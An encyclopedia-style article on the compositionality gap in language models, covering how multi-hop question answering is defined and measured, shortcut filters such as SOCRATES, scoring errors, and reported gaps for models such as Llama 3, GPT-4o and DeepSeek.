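# The compositionality gap in multi-hop question answering by language models

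## Multi-hop questions, sub-questions and the gap between them

Multi-hop question answering is the task of answering questions that require combining two or more facts. Researchers use it to test language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This training lets them answer many questions from memory. A common example asks which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The answer is chief of protocol of the United States, because Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer and later held that post.

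The question comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a test set of about 113,000 questions, most of which crowd workers wrote from pairs of linked Wikipedia paragraphs. Each single-fact step in such a question is a hop, and a sub-question asks for one hop. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) splits the Temple question into two sub-questions, who portrayed Corliss Archer in the film and what government position that woman held. The bridge entity is the answer to the first sub-question and the subject of the second, and its name does not appear in the original question. Yang and colleagues introduced the term with a simpler example, the birth date of the singer and songwriter of Radiohead, where the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

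Some questions written with two hops can be answered with only one. In the usual form of the HotpotQA test, the model receives ten paragraphs along with the question. Two are gold paragraphs, which the experimenters know to contain the needed facts, and eight are distractors. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, noticed that only one actress in the ten paragraphs for the Temple question ever held a government position, so a reader can pick her out without considering the film. Reaching the right answer while skipping a hop in this way is called a shortcut. Min and colleagues sorted 100 HotpotQA questions with a bridge entity by hand and judged that only 27 required both hops. Another 35 could be answered with one hop because the distractors were weak, as in the Temple question, and 26 contained so much redundant detail that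 part of the question was enough. A model that answers from memory, without the paragraphs, cannot use that kind of elimination, but it may have a shortcut of its own, such as a remembered link between the question's subject and the answer.

### Chain questions and combining questions

The Temple question is a chain question, meaning that each answer feeds the next sub-question and the last sub-answer, here chief of protocol, is also the final answer. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, relied on this property when they wrote sub-questions for 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They left a blank in the second sub-question, filled it with the bridge entity, and expected the answer to match that of the original question.

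Other multi-hop questions are combining questions, in which the sub-answers must still be compared, sorted, counted or used in a calculation. For example, answering "Which came first, the telephone or flight?" means finding the dates of Bell's telephone (1876) and the Wright brothers' aeroplane (1903), then comparing them. Yang and colleagues included a question that needs two such operations. To find whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams, one must count each player's teams and then compare the counts. They also found questions that describe the answer by several properties. One way to answer these is to list everything that has each property and keep the items that appear on every list.

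The two kinds can occur in one question. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) generated 192,606 questions from templates and sorted them into four types, which map onto the two kinds as follows.

| Type in Ho and colleagues | Example | Kind | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film? | Chain | 86,979 |
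| Inference | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? | Chain | 7,478 |
| Comparison | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? | Combining | 57,989 |
| Bridge comparison | Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet? | Two chains, then a comparison | 40,160 |

A question's wording does not always show each hop separately. In the Lincoln question, the phrase "maternal grandfather" contains two hops, first to Lincoln's mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln, and then to her father, James Hanks. The question about the two films requires four lookups (two directors and two birth dates) before the comparison. In the whole set, 51 percent of questions end in a comparison of some kind.

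Distinguishing chain questions from combining questions helps locate a model's errors. The last sub-answer of a chain question is also the final answer, so a model that has written it down correctly can fail only by not repeating it. On a combining question, a model can get both dates right and still name the wrong invention. Combining questions also tend to be easier to guess. With two candidates, a random guess is right half the time, but it is very unlikely to produce a chain question's answer such as "chief of protocol".

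### Answering at once and answering in steps

A model can answer a multi-hop question with or without writing out intermediate steps, and results from one setting do not carry over to the other. In direct answering, the model gives its answer at once, so any work on the bridge entity has to happen inside the network. In a chain of thought, the model first writes out its reasoning, typically including the name "Shirley Temple", and then answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tested GPT-4o on questions chosen to rule out shortcuts. GPT-4o composed the facts correctly 92.8 percent of the time with a chain of thought and 7.6 percent of the time without one. A claim that a model "can" or "cannot" put two facts together therefore means little unless it specifies whether the model was allowed to write out its reasoning.

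Decomposition goes a step further than free reasoning: the experimenter or the model splits the question into explicit sub-questions, which the model answers separately or in sequence. Integration is producing the final answer from the sub-answers. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares three arrangements that share one gold decomposition, a list of sub-questions verified in advance. The model answers the whole question directly, answers all the sub-questions in a single call, or gets them one at a time, with each answer filled into the next sub-question. Since the plan is the same throughout, differences in accuracy come from how the model carries it out.

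Chain of thought and decomposition overlap in practice. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to break the question into sub-questions, answer each from the supplied text and combine the results, all in one response. The paper labels this a generic chain of thought, but it is also a decomposition in the ordinary sense of the word.

### The compositionality gap

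A model that answers the Temple question wrongly may lack the fact of who was in the film, in which case the error doesn't show whether it can combine the facts it has. The compositionality gap excludes such cases by considering only questions whose sub-questions the model answers correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model still gets wrong when they are asked in composed form. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes the gap in essentially these terms, as failure on two-hop questions despite success on the matching single facts.

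The name goes back to Ofir Press and colleagues, who in 2022 studied the GPT-3 family, a set of OpenAI models that share a design and differ in size. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, the questions concerned celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, and each required the model to recall two facts. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) gives the main result: as the models grew, their accuracy on single-hop questions rose faster than their accuracy on multi-hop questions, and the gap did not shrink. (Press and colleagues also proposed a remedy, self-ask, in which the model poses and answers its own follow-up questions.)

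Larger models can answer more multi-hop questions correctly even if the compositionality gap stays the same. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 20 questions out of 100 and answers 15 of those questions correctly, while a large model knows both facts for 60 and answers 45 correctly. The large model gets three times as many multi-hop questions right, entirely because it knows both facts for three times as many. Each model still fails on a quarter of the questions for which it knows both facts, so the gap is 25 percent for both.

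The 2022 finding was surprising because scale seemed to improve only recall in GPT-3, when one might have expected it to improve composition too. The survey concludes that the ability to reason does not depend on a model's size, but evidence from one family of models and one kind of question is too narrow to support that. Khandelwal and Pavlick later found that the gap narrows with size in newer families, though it does not close.

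An earlier sign of this difficulty came from *oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019), which gave eight reasoning tests to five versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that learn by filling in blanks. One test, called encyclopedic composition, asked questions such as "When did the band where John Lennon played first form?" and offered three answers to choose from. So that models would not fail for lack of knowledge, Talmor and colleagues first trained them on all the single facts involved, including those behind the evaluation questions, and then on the composed questions. Each model's best accuracy was between 46 and 53 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing and 54 percent for a simpler baseline without fill-in-the-blank pre-training.

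This closely resembles a compositionality gap, but some unknown part of the failure may be faulty recall. Talmor and colleagues did not report how many of the single facts the models could reproduce after the first round of training, and a model does not necessarily retain every fact it sees in training. The wrong options were also hard, for instance a year close to the correct one.

A second probe in the same work avoids much of this difficulty because it needs no encyclopedic facts. The largest RoBERTa model, without further training, correctly identified the older of two people from their ages in 98 percent of cases. Talmor and colleagues then listed three ages in a sentence and asked whether the first, second or third person was the oldest. Accuracy without further training dropped to 29 percent, slightly below chance. Besides comparing more ages, the model had to turn the result into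 a position in the list, and the wording was different. Still, skill at the simple comparison did not carry over to a question that builds on it.

### Asking, answering, combining

According to the prompt in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, a model that answers a multi-hop question in steps has to ask the right sub-questions, answer them, and combine the answers. Any of these steps can go wrong. The telephone question shows how much can depend on the first. The telephone came before the Wright brothers' aeroplane but nearly a century after the Montgolfier balloon of 1783, so the answer depends on which of the two "flight" means. A model that picks the wrong sub-question can recall and compare the dates correctly and still give an answer that the questioner did not want.

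The compositionality gap counts only questions whose sub-answers the model gets right, so it rules out not knowing those answers as an explanation. It does not separate the other two explanations, failing to find the sub-questions and failing to combine their answers. The experimenter wrote the sub-questions, so answering them correctly does not show that the model would have come up with them itself. When the model then fails on the Temple question under direct answering, it may not have worked out that the question was about Shirley Temple, or it may have identified her but failed to use that to reach the final answer. The gap counts both as the same error, although they call for different remedies. An experimenter can begin to tell which of the three steps fails by supplying gold sub-questions, so that the model does not have to find them, and then gold sub-answers as well, so that it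 only has to combine them.

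## How to measure the compositionality gap

To measure the gap, an experimenter writes composed questions with matching sub-questions, asks the model each sub-question separately, and scores the answers. The experimenter then takes the composed questions whose sub-questions the model answered correctly and counts how many of these composed questions the model gets wrong. Published figures differ partly because experimenters carry out these steps differently and partly because they divide the final count by different totals.

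### From questions to counts

Every composed question needs sub-questions that match its hops exactly. Tang and colleagues obtained these by splitting existing multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. *MuSiQue* (2021) instead builds multi-hop questions by joining single-hop questions from a large pool, so the sub-questions and their answers are available from the start. It joins two questions if the answer to one is a named entity that the other mentions, and the composed question describes this entity instead of naming it.

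The experimenter asks each sub-question in a separate prompt. A sub-question about the bridge entity must name it, so that a mistake on one hop cannot affect the answer to the next. In the Temple question, that sub-question is "Which government position did Shirley Temple hold?" *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to questions that mix everyday knowledge with arithmetic. One of its composed questions lists the tools in a garage, with the number of each, and asks how many items belong in a cabinet for electrical equipment. The first sub-question asks which tools are electrical. The second names the power drill, the extension cords and the leaf blower, and asks only for the total, which is five.

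The model should be allowed the same amount of written reasoning on the composed question as on the sub-questions, since otherwise the gap partly reflects the change of format. Khandelwal and Pavlick asked for direct answers to both kinds of question, with ten solved examples before each question. Alazraki and colleagues asked for a chain of thought on both.

Researchers usually score an answer by checking whether it exactly matches the gold answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, or by asking another language model whether the two agree. Each question then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model answered all its sub-questions correctly and whether it answered the composed question correctly.

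### One set of answers, four percentages

Suppose an experimenter tests a model on 200 two-hop questions. The model answers both sub-questions correctly for 120 of them. It answers 90 of the two-hop questions themselves correctly, including 72 of those 120.

| | Composed question right | Composed question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sub-questions right | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| At least one sub-question wrong | 18 | 62 | 80 |
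| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The 48 questions in the top row are the failures of interest. Researchers have turned counts like these into at least four different figures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional gap | 48 / 120 | 40% |
| Share of all questions | 48 / 200 | 24% |
| Share of wrong answers | 48 / 110 | 43.6% |
| Difference of averages | 60% − 45% | 15 points |

The conditional gap is the compositionality gap as defined earlier. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, write it as R = |E| / |G|, where G is the set of questions whose parts the model knows and E is the set of those it still gets wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap as the proportion of examples with both hops right and the composition wrong. This definition doesn't specify the denominator, so it would fit 24 percent as well as 40, but their results make clear that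 they also divide by the examples with all hops right. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports the complement, the share of two-hop questions answered correctly when both sub-questions are right, which would be 60 percent here.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides by the total number of questions and reports a "composition gap" of 33 to 48 percent on 354 mathematics problems, depending on the model. Its criterion is also stricter, because a problem counts only if the model fails it even after receiving a list of the intermediate steps and their answers. The choice of problems, however, raises the percentages. Wang and colleagues kept only problems that one small model had failed in all eight attempts while solving each intermediate step at least once. Because the set was selected for apparent failures to compose,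 the percentages are useful for comparing models on it but are a poor guide to mathematics problems in general.

Meng and colleagues report compositional failure in "up to 18% of cases" in their abstract, where by their definition the cases are two-hop questions that the model answered incorrectly. This share can rise even as a model gets better at composing. Suppose a newer model answers both sub-questions correctly for 180 of the 200 two-hop questions, but gets the full question wrong for 36 of those 180 and for 15 of the other 20. Its conditional gap is 20 percent, half that of the older model. But failures to compose make up 36 of its 51 wrong answers, or 71 percent, because it makes few other mistakes.

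*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) also reports that systems that search for documents before answering were wrong 58.6 percent of the time, on average, when the search had found text for every hop. This measure differs from the compositionality gap because finding the text does not establish that the model could have answered each sub-question from it.

### What averages hide

Alazraki and colleagues define the gap as a difference of averages. Across 16 models, both steps of a question were right 80 percent of the time and the composed question 51 percent of the time, a gap of 29 points. The calculation is simple, but questions that a model gets right despite a wrong sub-answer cancel out some of its failures to compose. In the invented example, the model failed to compose on 48 of the 200 questions and got 18 right despite a wrong sub-answer, so the difference is 30 questions,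 or 15 points.

The two averages do not determine the conditional gap. If the model got both sub-questions right for 60 percent of the questions and the composed question right for 45 percent, the conditional gap could be anything from 25 to 92 percent. With 200 questions, it is 25 percent if all 90 correct composed answers fall among the 120 questions whose sub-questions the model answered correctly, and 92 percent if only 10 do, the fewest possible.

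Published results contain the same problem. Alazraki and colleagues also tested the models on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-hop knowledge questions from Press and colleagues. Both sub-questions were right 53 percent of the time and the composed question 52 percent, so they call the gap negligible. They also report that over 80 percent of the wrong composed answers involved at least one wrong sub-answer. This leaves room for nearly a fifth of the wrong answers to be failures to compose, or almost 10 percent of all questions, which would make the conditional gap as high as 18 percent. For the AgentCoMa questions, where about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from questions with both steps right, the same arithmetic turns a difference of 29 points into a conditional gap of about 46 percent. (Both conversions are rough because they combine averages over several models.)

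The difference can be negative. In the AgentCoMa study, crowd workers answered 82.8 percent of the composed questions correctly, but they answered both sub-questions correctly only 78.9 percent of the time. Different people answered the parts of each question, so the data cannot be used to measure how often one person who knew both parts failed to combine them.

Comparing accuracy on composed questions with accuracy on *single* sub-questions is even more misleading. Suppose a model answers each of two sub-questions correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors on the two are independent. It will answer both correctly 81 percent of the time. If it then answers 81 percent of the composed questions correctly, it has lost nothing in composing them, even though its accuracy is nine points lower than on single sub-questions.

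*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) measures the gap on questions that chain two grade-school math problems, where the answer to the first is a number in the second. The expected accuracy is the product of the model's accuracies on the two separate sets of problems, and the gap is the actual accuracy minus that product. A model with 90 percent accuracy on each set and 70 percent on the chained problems would have an expected accuracy of 81 percent and a gap of −11 points.

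Multiplying the accuracies on each hop to predict how often a model gets both right works only if the hops are independent, which is plausible for unrelated mathematics problems but less so for facts. A model that can correctly name the director of a famous film is more likely than usual to give the director's birth date correctly. On Bamboogle, average accuracy was 69 percent on each hop, which predicts 48 percent for both, but the models got both right 53 percent of the time. Some of the difference may come from averaging over strong and weak models. The conditional gap avoids the issue because it requires checking, for each question, whether the model got both parts right.

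Repeated attempts can also create an apparent gap. Some experimenters let a model try each question several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an example with two attempts and two sub-problems, each of which the model solves half the time. When the sub-problems are tested separately, the model has a 75 percent chance of solving each one at least once, and a 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25 percent, chance of solving both. The composed problem requires both solutions in the same attempt, which happens a quarter of the time, so the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or 43.75 percent. The result is a gap of 12.5 percentage points even though the model composes perfectly.

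The effect can be much larger when a model rarely solves the parts. With eight attempts and a 20 percent chance of solving each part, the model would pass both separate tests 69 percent of the time but solve the composed problem only 28 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues count one success in eight attempts as a pass. Their measure of the gap is less affected by this problem because it also requires the model to fail when given the intermediate answers, and with those answers the model doesn't have to solve every part in a single attempt.

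### Facts that a model only half knows

A single correct answer to a sub-question may be due to luck or to the experimenter's wording. Suppose a model recalls each of two dates in four out of five contexts. Even if it answers both sub-questions correctly, it has to recall the dates again for the composed question, and it will recall both only 64 percent of the time, assuming independence. The conditional gap would be 36 percent even if the model never failed to combine the dates it recalled.

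Yu and colleagues deal with this by counting a question only if it passes two tests. They wrote four wordings of each of 79 dated historical facts. The procedure works as follows for the question of whether the telephone or flight came first.

1. The model answers several wordings of a question about the date of the telephone, and several about the date of powered flight. It must get all of them right.
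2. The model answers the sub-questions of the composed question, each in isolation. It must get these right as well.
3. The model answers the composed question. If it is wrong, the case counts as a residual composition failure.

Most earlier measurements tested only the sub-questions. When Yu and colleagues did this with their own data, failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model. Of the questions that passed the sub-question test, 15 to 44 percent failed the second test (an appendix gives 14 to 48 percent). Unstable knowledge therefore noticeably inflates the usual measure, but it accounts for a small part of the failures in their data, where most models failed well over half of the longer questions.

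The stricter test leaves fewer questions to analyze. If a model reliably recalls 88 percent of facts, it will recall both facts for about 77 percent of two-fact questions, but all eight for only 36 percent of eight-fact questions. In the group with the longest questions, at most 37 questions per model remained. Those questions also involve the facts that the model recalls most reliably, so the result may not hold for facts it recalls less reliably.

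The same issue affects any test that requires all parts to be right. Wang and colleagues point out that splitting a problem into more steps makes their test stricter, since the model has to solve every one. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model can solve all the parts of the same problem because one split it into more steps.

A composed question may also be harder for reasons unrelated to composition, such as its length. Alazraki and colleagues checked this by adding the numbers from the arithmetic step to the everyday-knowledge sub-questions, where the numbers were irrelevant. Accuracy fell for most models, and more for small ones, but much less than on the composed questions. Length and distracting detail can therefore explain only a minor part of the gap on their test.

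### Shortcuts

Shortcuts let a model answer composed questions correctly without combining the underlying facts, which makes the gap look too small. Unstable facts have the opposite effect. SOCRATES, the test set from *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, is meant to exclude shortcuts when a model answers from memory. The paper gives the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, and texts about her mention the United States often enough that a model could link the two directly.

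SOCRATES is built from pairs of facts in Wikidata, a public database. It excludes pairs in which another simple relation connects the subject to the answer, as Johansson's country of birth does. It also excludes questions whose wording gives away the bridge entity. For instance, a question about the country of the University of Washington hardly requires a lookup. This leaves roughly 100,000 candidate questions.

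The designers then removed every question whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the model's training data. Most companies do not publish that data, so the designers instead searched about 4.8 billion distinct documents from six public collections of training text. They dropped a question if any name for its subject and any name for its answer occurred in the same document. This left 7,232 questions.

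If the model answers a multi-hop question correctly, the experimenter asks it again without the identifying detail, for example which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year "the person" was born. If the model still gives the right answer, it may have guessed a common one, so the question does not count. Correct responses also do not count if the model lists several candidates or writes out the bridge entity first, since the test is of direct answering. Among the remaining questions for which the model knows both facts, the score is the percentage it answers correctly. The conditional gap is 100 percent minus this score.

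Accuracy depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When it was a country, GPT-4o answered 84.5 percent of the composed questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6 percent. When it was a year, the figures were 5.7 and 6.7 percent. GPT-4o's compositionality gap was therefore 15.5 percent for countries and 94.3 percent for years.

GPT-4o's overall score of 7.6 percent is close to its score on year questions alone, because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, or 96 percent, have a year as the bridge entity. Only 166 have a country. This imbalance came mostly from the filter, which removed nearly all questions of some types because their subjects and answers appear together so often. GPT-4o would have scored much higher on a more even mix of questions.

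To see how much the precautions matter, the designers built a second set with almost the same mix of question types but without the filters. Models scored about three times as high on it. The designers also examined Compositional Celebrities, the questions that Press and colleagues had used. In 85 percent of them, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document of a single public training collection. The share was 100 percent for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country and 21 percent for questions about the country's name in Urdu.

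Appearing in the same document does not prove that a model learned a shortcut, so the 85 percent measures exposure to the risk. The filter can also miss documents, because private training data may contain some that the public collections lack. The designers extended the check to the whole web through Google Search, and the high scores on some types of question persisted, so missed documents are unlikely to explain them.

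Guessing is harder to rule out on questions that combine facts, such as comparisons. SOCRATES leaves out comparisons because they offer only two possible answers. A model that picks at random between them will be right half the time, so a measured gap of 20 percent could mean that the model fails to make the comparison on 40 percent of the questions.

When the experimenter supplies documents, the shortcut is usually in the documents. Meng and colleagues removed every question that the tested models could answer with at least one required document missing, which left 1,312 of the 3,417 questions in two test sets. This filter also removes questions that the models can answer from memory. An alternative is to add stronger distractors, but Min and colleagues found this hard to do well. They trained a model that reads each paragraph separately and so cannot connect two of them. Given the usual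 ten HotpotQA paragraphs, it scored 67 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answer. With 500 paragraphs from a Wikipedia search, the score dropped to 39, but much of the drop occurred because the search missed needed paragraphs. Adding these back raised the score to 53.

### Scoring errors

A correct answer in the wrong format counts as a failure to compose if the scoring method rejects it. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 composed answers that had passed both gates but counted as failures, taken from two smaller tests that accompany their main one. They judged 181 (72 percent) to be structural failures, meaning errors in putting the facts together. In the other 70, they found that the reasoning was largely correct and the problem was in the scoring or the format. The most common structural error, with 88 cases, was confusion about the order of events or when a period began or ended.

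The 72 percent figure is probably too high. It includes 27 cases in which the model declined to answer, which may reflect caution more than an inability to combine facts. Some of the published examples are also doubtful. In one, the question was what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. The model answered Yuri Gagarin's flight, which took place in 1961 and fits the question as printed. The expected answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the review lists the case as a structural failure.

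Wang and colleagues found a similar amount of error in mathematics, where a program checks the answers. A language model reviewed the problems in their composition gap and flagged 22 to 29 percent, depending on the model tested, as checker or format errors. Without these, the gap falls from 33–48 percent of all problems to 24–37 percent. When they retested 18 problems they had earlier classed as genuine failures to compose, they found that 5 had defective reference answers.

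A language model used as the judge can also wrongly reject answers. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for their main results, and one of them rechecked 225 of its decisions by hand. Gemini had accepted only 57 percent of the answers that the human accepted, though the sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the usual error rate is probably lower. Wrongly rejecting a sub-answer removes a question from the count, while wrongly rejecting a composed answer adds a failure.

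The wording of the prompt also affects the measured gap. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same 122 composed questions in three formats, using only facts that the model had recalled correctly. It answered 26 percent correctly when the prompt asked for a few sentences of reasoning and a marked answer, 20 percent when it asked for the marked answer alone, and 16 percent in plain text. Much of the drop came from questions the model declined to answer, which rose from 3 percent in the first format to 46 percent in plain text. Only 24 of the 122 questions received the same answer in all three formats. The gap on these questions was therefore 74, 80 or 84 percent, depending on the format.

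### What a gap figure has to state

A published gap is easiest to compare with others if it comes with the four counts behind it (72, 48, 18 and 62 in the invented example), because readers can then calculate any of the measures without guessing the denominator. The publication should also state the rule for counting a sub-question as known, since requiring one correct answer is much weaker than requiring correct answers to every paraphrase, and requiring one success in eight attempts is weaker still.

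A report of the gap should state the test conditions: whether the model could write out its reasoning, the prompt, the limit on response length, and the scoring method with its error rate on a hand-checked sample. The length limit can greatly affect the result. Wang and colleagues selected 354 problems that a small model had failed with a limit of 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the same model solved 76 of them when they ran it again with a limit of 16,000.

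A report should also describe the questions, including the proportion of chain and combining questions, the types of bridge entity, and any filters against shortcuts. If the experimenter selected questions because some model had failed them, the report should mention it. A model that knows more facts is also tested on more composed questions about obscure facts, which can distort comparisons between models. SOCRATES therefore compares models only on questions for which all of them know both facts.

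Finally, the number of questions limits the precision of the measured gap. If a model fails 48 of 120 questions, its gap is 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 31 to 49 percent. A second model with a gap of 35 percent on a set of the same size may therefore be no better at composing.

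## How large the gap is, by model and by year

Compositionality gaps reported in different years were measured on different questions, so they do not form a time series. GPT-4o's gap, for example, was 49 percent on Khandelwal and Pavlick's mix of tasks and 92 percent on SOCRATES, where nearly every bridge entity is a year. Comparisons within one study are more informative about models than comparisons across years. The most useful is by Khandelwal and Pavlick, who gave the same prompts to models of very different sizes.

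### Eighteen tasks with two hops

Khandelwal and Pavlick assembled 18 tasks, each with 743 to 4,996 examples. Nine chain facts, for example from a book to its author to the author's birth year, or from a national park to its country to the country's capital. The other nine need little or no encyclopedic knowledge. In some, the model must find the opposite of a word and translate it into Spanish, German or French. In others, it must add 10 or 100 to a number and double the result, or drop the last letter of a word and spell the rest backwards.

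The prompts give examples instead of a written question. For the song task, the model sees ten song titles, each followed by its artist's birth year, and then an eleventh title. If that title is "Heartbreak Hotel", the right answer is 1935, the year Elvis Presley was born. Separate prompts, also with ten examples, test whether the model can go from the song to the artist and from the artist to the birth year. When a task's two operations can be done in either order, Khandelwal and Pavlick counted an example only if the model could do the steps in both orders.

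Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts, and the usual measure of a model's size) had a gap of 20 to 100 percent, depending on the task. Across the tasks, the share of examples for which the model got every hop right was uncorrelated with the share for which it also got the composition right. For six of the 18 tasks, including the one about songs, Khandelwal and Pavlick found fewer than ten usable examples in which the model got both right.

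Some of these failures may come from the format. Ten song titles followed by years look like a list of release dates, and a model that treats them as one will answer wrongly even if it could easily combine the two facts. To answer correctly, it has to detect that the years are too early and infer what they stand for. Changing the layout of the prompt made no significant difference. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", a clear gap remained, but it shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

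The instruction names both steps, as an ordinary multi-hop question does. For example, "When was the singer of Heartbreak Hotel born?" mentions both the singer and the birth. The version with instructions is therefore closer to the questions that Press and colleagues asked in 2022. The main results below come from prompts without instructions, so they probably overstate the gap that large models would show on such questions.

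### Larger models and models that reason first

To compare models, Khandelwal and Pavlick used 100 examples from each of four tasks: opposites in Spanish; adding 100 and doubling; parks and capitals; and books and birth years.

| Comparison | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
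| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini, which reasons first | 49% | 18% |

In both families, the gap narrowed as models grew, but by less with each increase in size. Llama 3's gap did not narrow between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

That plateau is less certain than the decline before it. The largest Llama 3 in the comparison had received extra training to follow instructions, so it differed from the 70-billion-parameter model in more than size. The sample is also small. A gap of 39 percent measured on all 400 examples would have a margin of error of about five points either way, and the model knew every hop in only some of them, which are the only ones that count. The larger models' tests also include more obscure facts, which can hide some improvement. None of this could plausibly account for the fall from 72 to 39 percent.

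The two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so their figures do not measure direct answering. Reasoning helped o4-mini far more than it helped DeepSeek-R1. Khandelwal and Pavlick decline to explain the difference, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it built o4-mini and both OpenAI models can use external tools. They note that the gap remains in both reasoning models. The format may again be part of the cause, since a model can reason at length about ten unexplained pairs and still infer the wrong rule.

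### Open models in 2026

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) avoid the guessing about rules by asking questions in plain English. They built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, using 30 relations such as director, founder and birth year. One two-hop question is "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They switched off the models' reasoning and kept a chain only if the model answered a separate question about each fact correctly.

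The open-weight models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37 to 64 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, so their gaps were 36 to 63 percent. They did much worse on longer chains, answering at most 12 percent of questions correctly at four or more hops.

Detkov and colleagues tried to prevent shortcuts by removing every chain in which Wikidata directly links two non-neighbouring entities, as well as chains in which an earlier entity's name gives away a later one. This filter is weaker than the document search behind SOCRATES, because two names can often appear in the same texts without a Wikidata link, so the true gap may be larger. However, they counted a fact as known after a single correct answer, which raises the measured gap.

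These figures look no better than the 39 percent for the largest Llama 3 or the 41 percent for DeepSeek-V3, but open models may still have improved. Detkov and colleagues asked about different facts, used a different format, and filtered out links that a model could have used.

Much smaller models can have gaps in the same range if the facts are famous enough. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains such as Eiffel Tower, France, Paris. The models knew all the single facts, except one that Llama-3.2-1B missed, but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 composed questions correctly, a gap of roughly 40 percent. A typical error was to stop at the bridge entity, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

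With 20 questions, a measured gap of 40 percent could reflect a true gap of anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. Rewording the questions also raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 12 to 14. The Eiffel Tower is so closely associated with Paris that a model hardly needs to identify France before answering "Paris". These small models are probably much worse than DeepSeek or Kimi at composing less familiar facts.

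### When the prompt contains the facts

The gap in the large open models nearly disappears on short chains when the models can read the facts instead of recalling them. Detkov and colleagues put the facts for each chain in the prompt, using invented names so that the models could not rely on memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations. All three models answered every two-hop question and at least 94 percent of three-hop questions correctly. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81 percent at four hops and 29 percent at six.

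Smaller models fail at this too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a birth year that the model can find only by following such a link. No model reliably did better than guessing among the three years, which is right a third of the time. Even 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text produced only a first sign of the ability. Other wordings, answer formats and network designs did not make it reliable.

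Yu and colleagues found something similar when they supplied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with invented facts about family relations, positions and numbers. It answered all the sub-questions correctly in 36 of 165 cases, and then failed most of the composed questions. (They give the failure rate as 89 percent, but their figures for the separate types of question add up to 28 failures out of 36, or 78 percent.)

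These results suggest that the ability to combine facts in a prompt improves greatly between small models and the largest open ones. Size may not be the only reason, because the models in *Physics of Language Models* had only general pretraining, without the later training that commercial models receive, and the three tests use different kinds of question.

The gap also depends on the kind of question. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of links among 50 to 60 nodes with random two-letter names and asked for any node exactly two links away from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour 99 to 100 percent of the time, but a node two links away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. Each node has about three neighbours, so a random guess at a node two links away would be right roughly one time in seven. Another 12 models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters,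 showed the same pattern. This task is harder than following a chain of named relations because the model must also check that no shorter route leads to the node it picks.

### What remains of the 2022 claim

Press and colleagues observed that larger GPT-3 models failed just as often as smaller ones to combine facts they knew. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) makes the weaker claim that increasing scale alone does not close the gap, and adds that size seems to help with the first hop much more than with the second.

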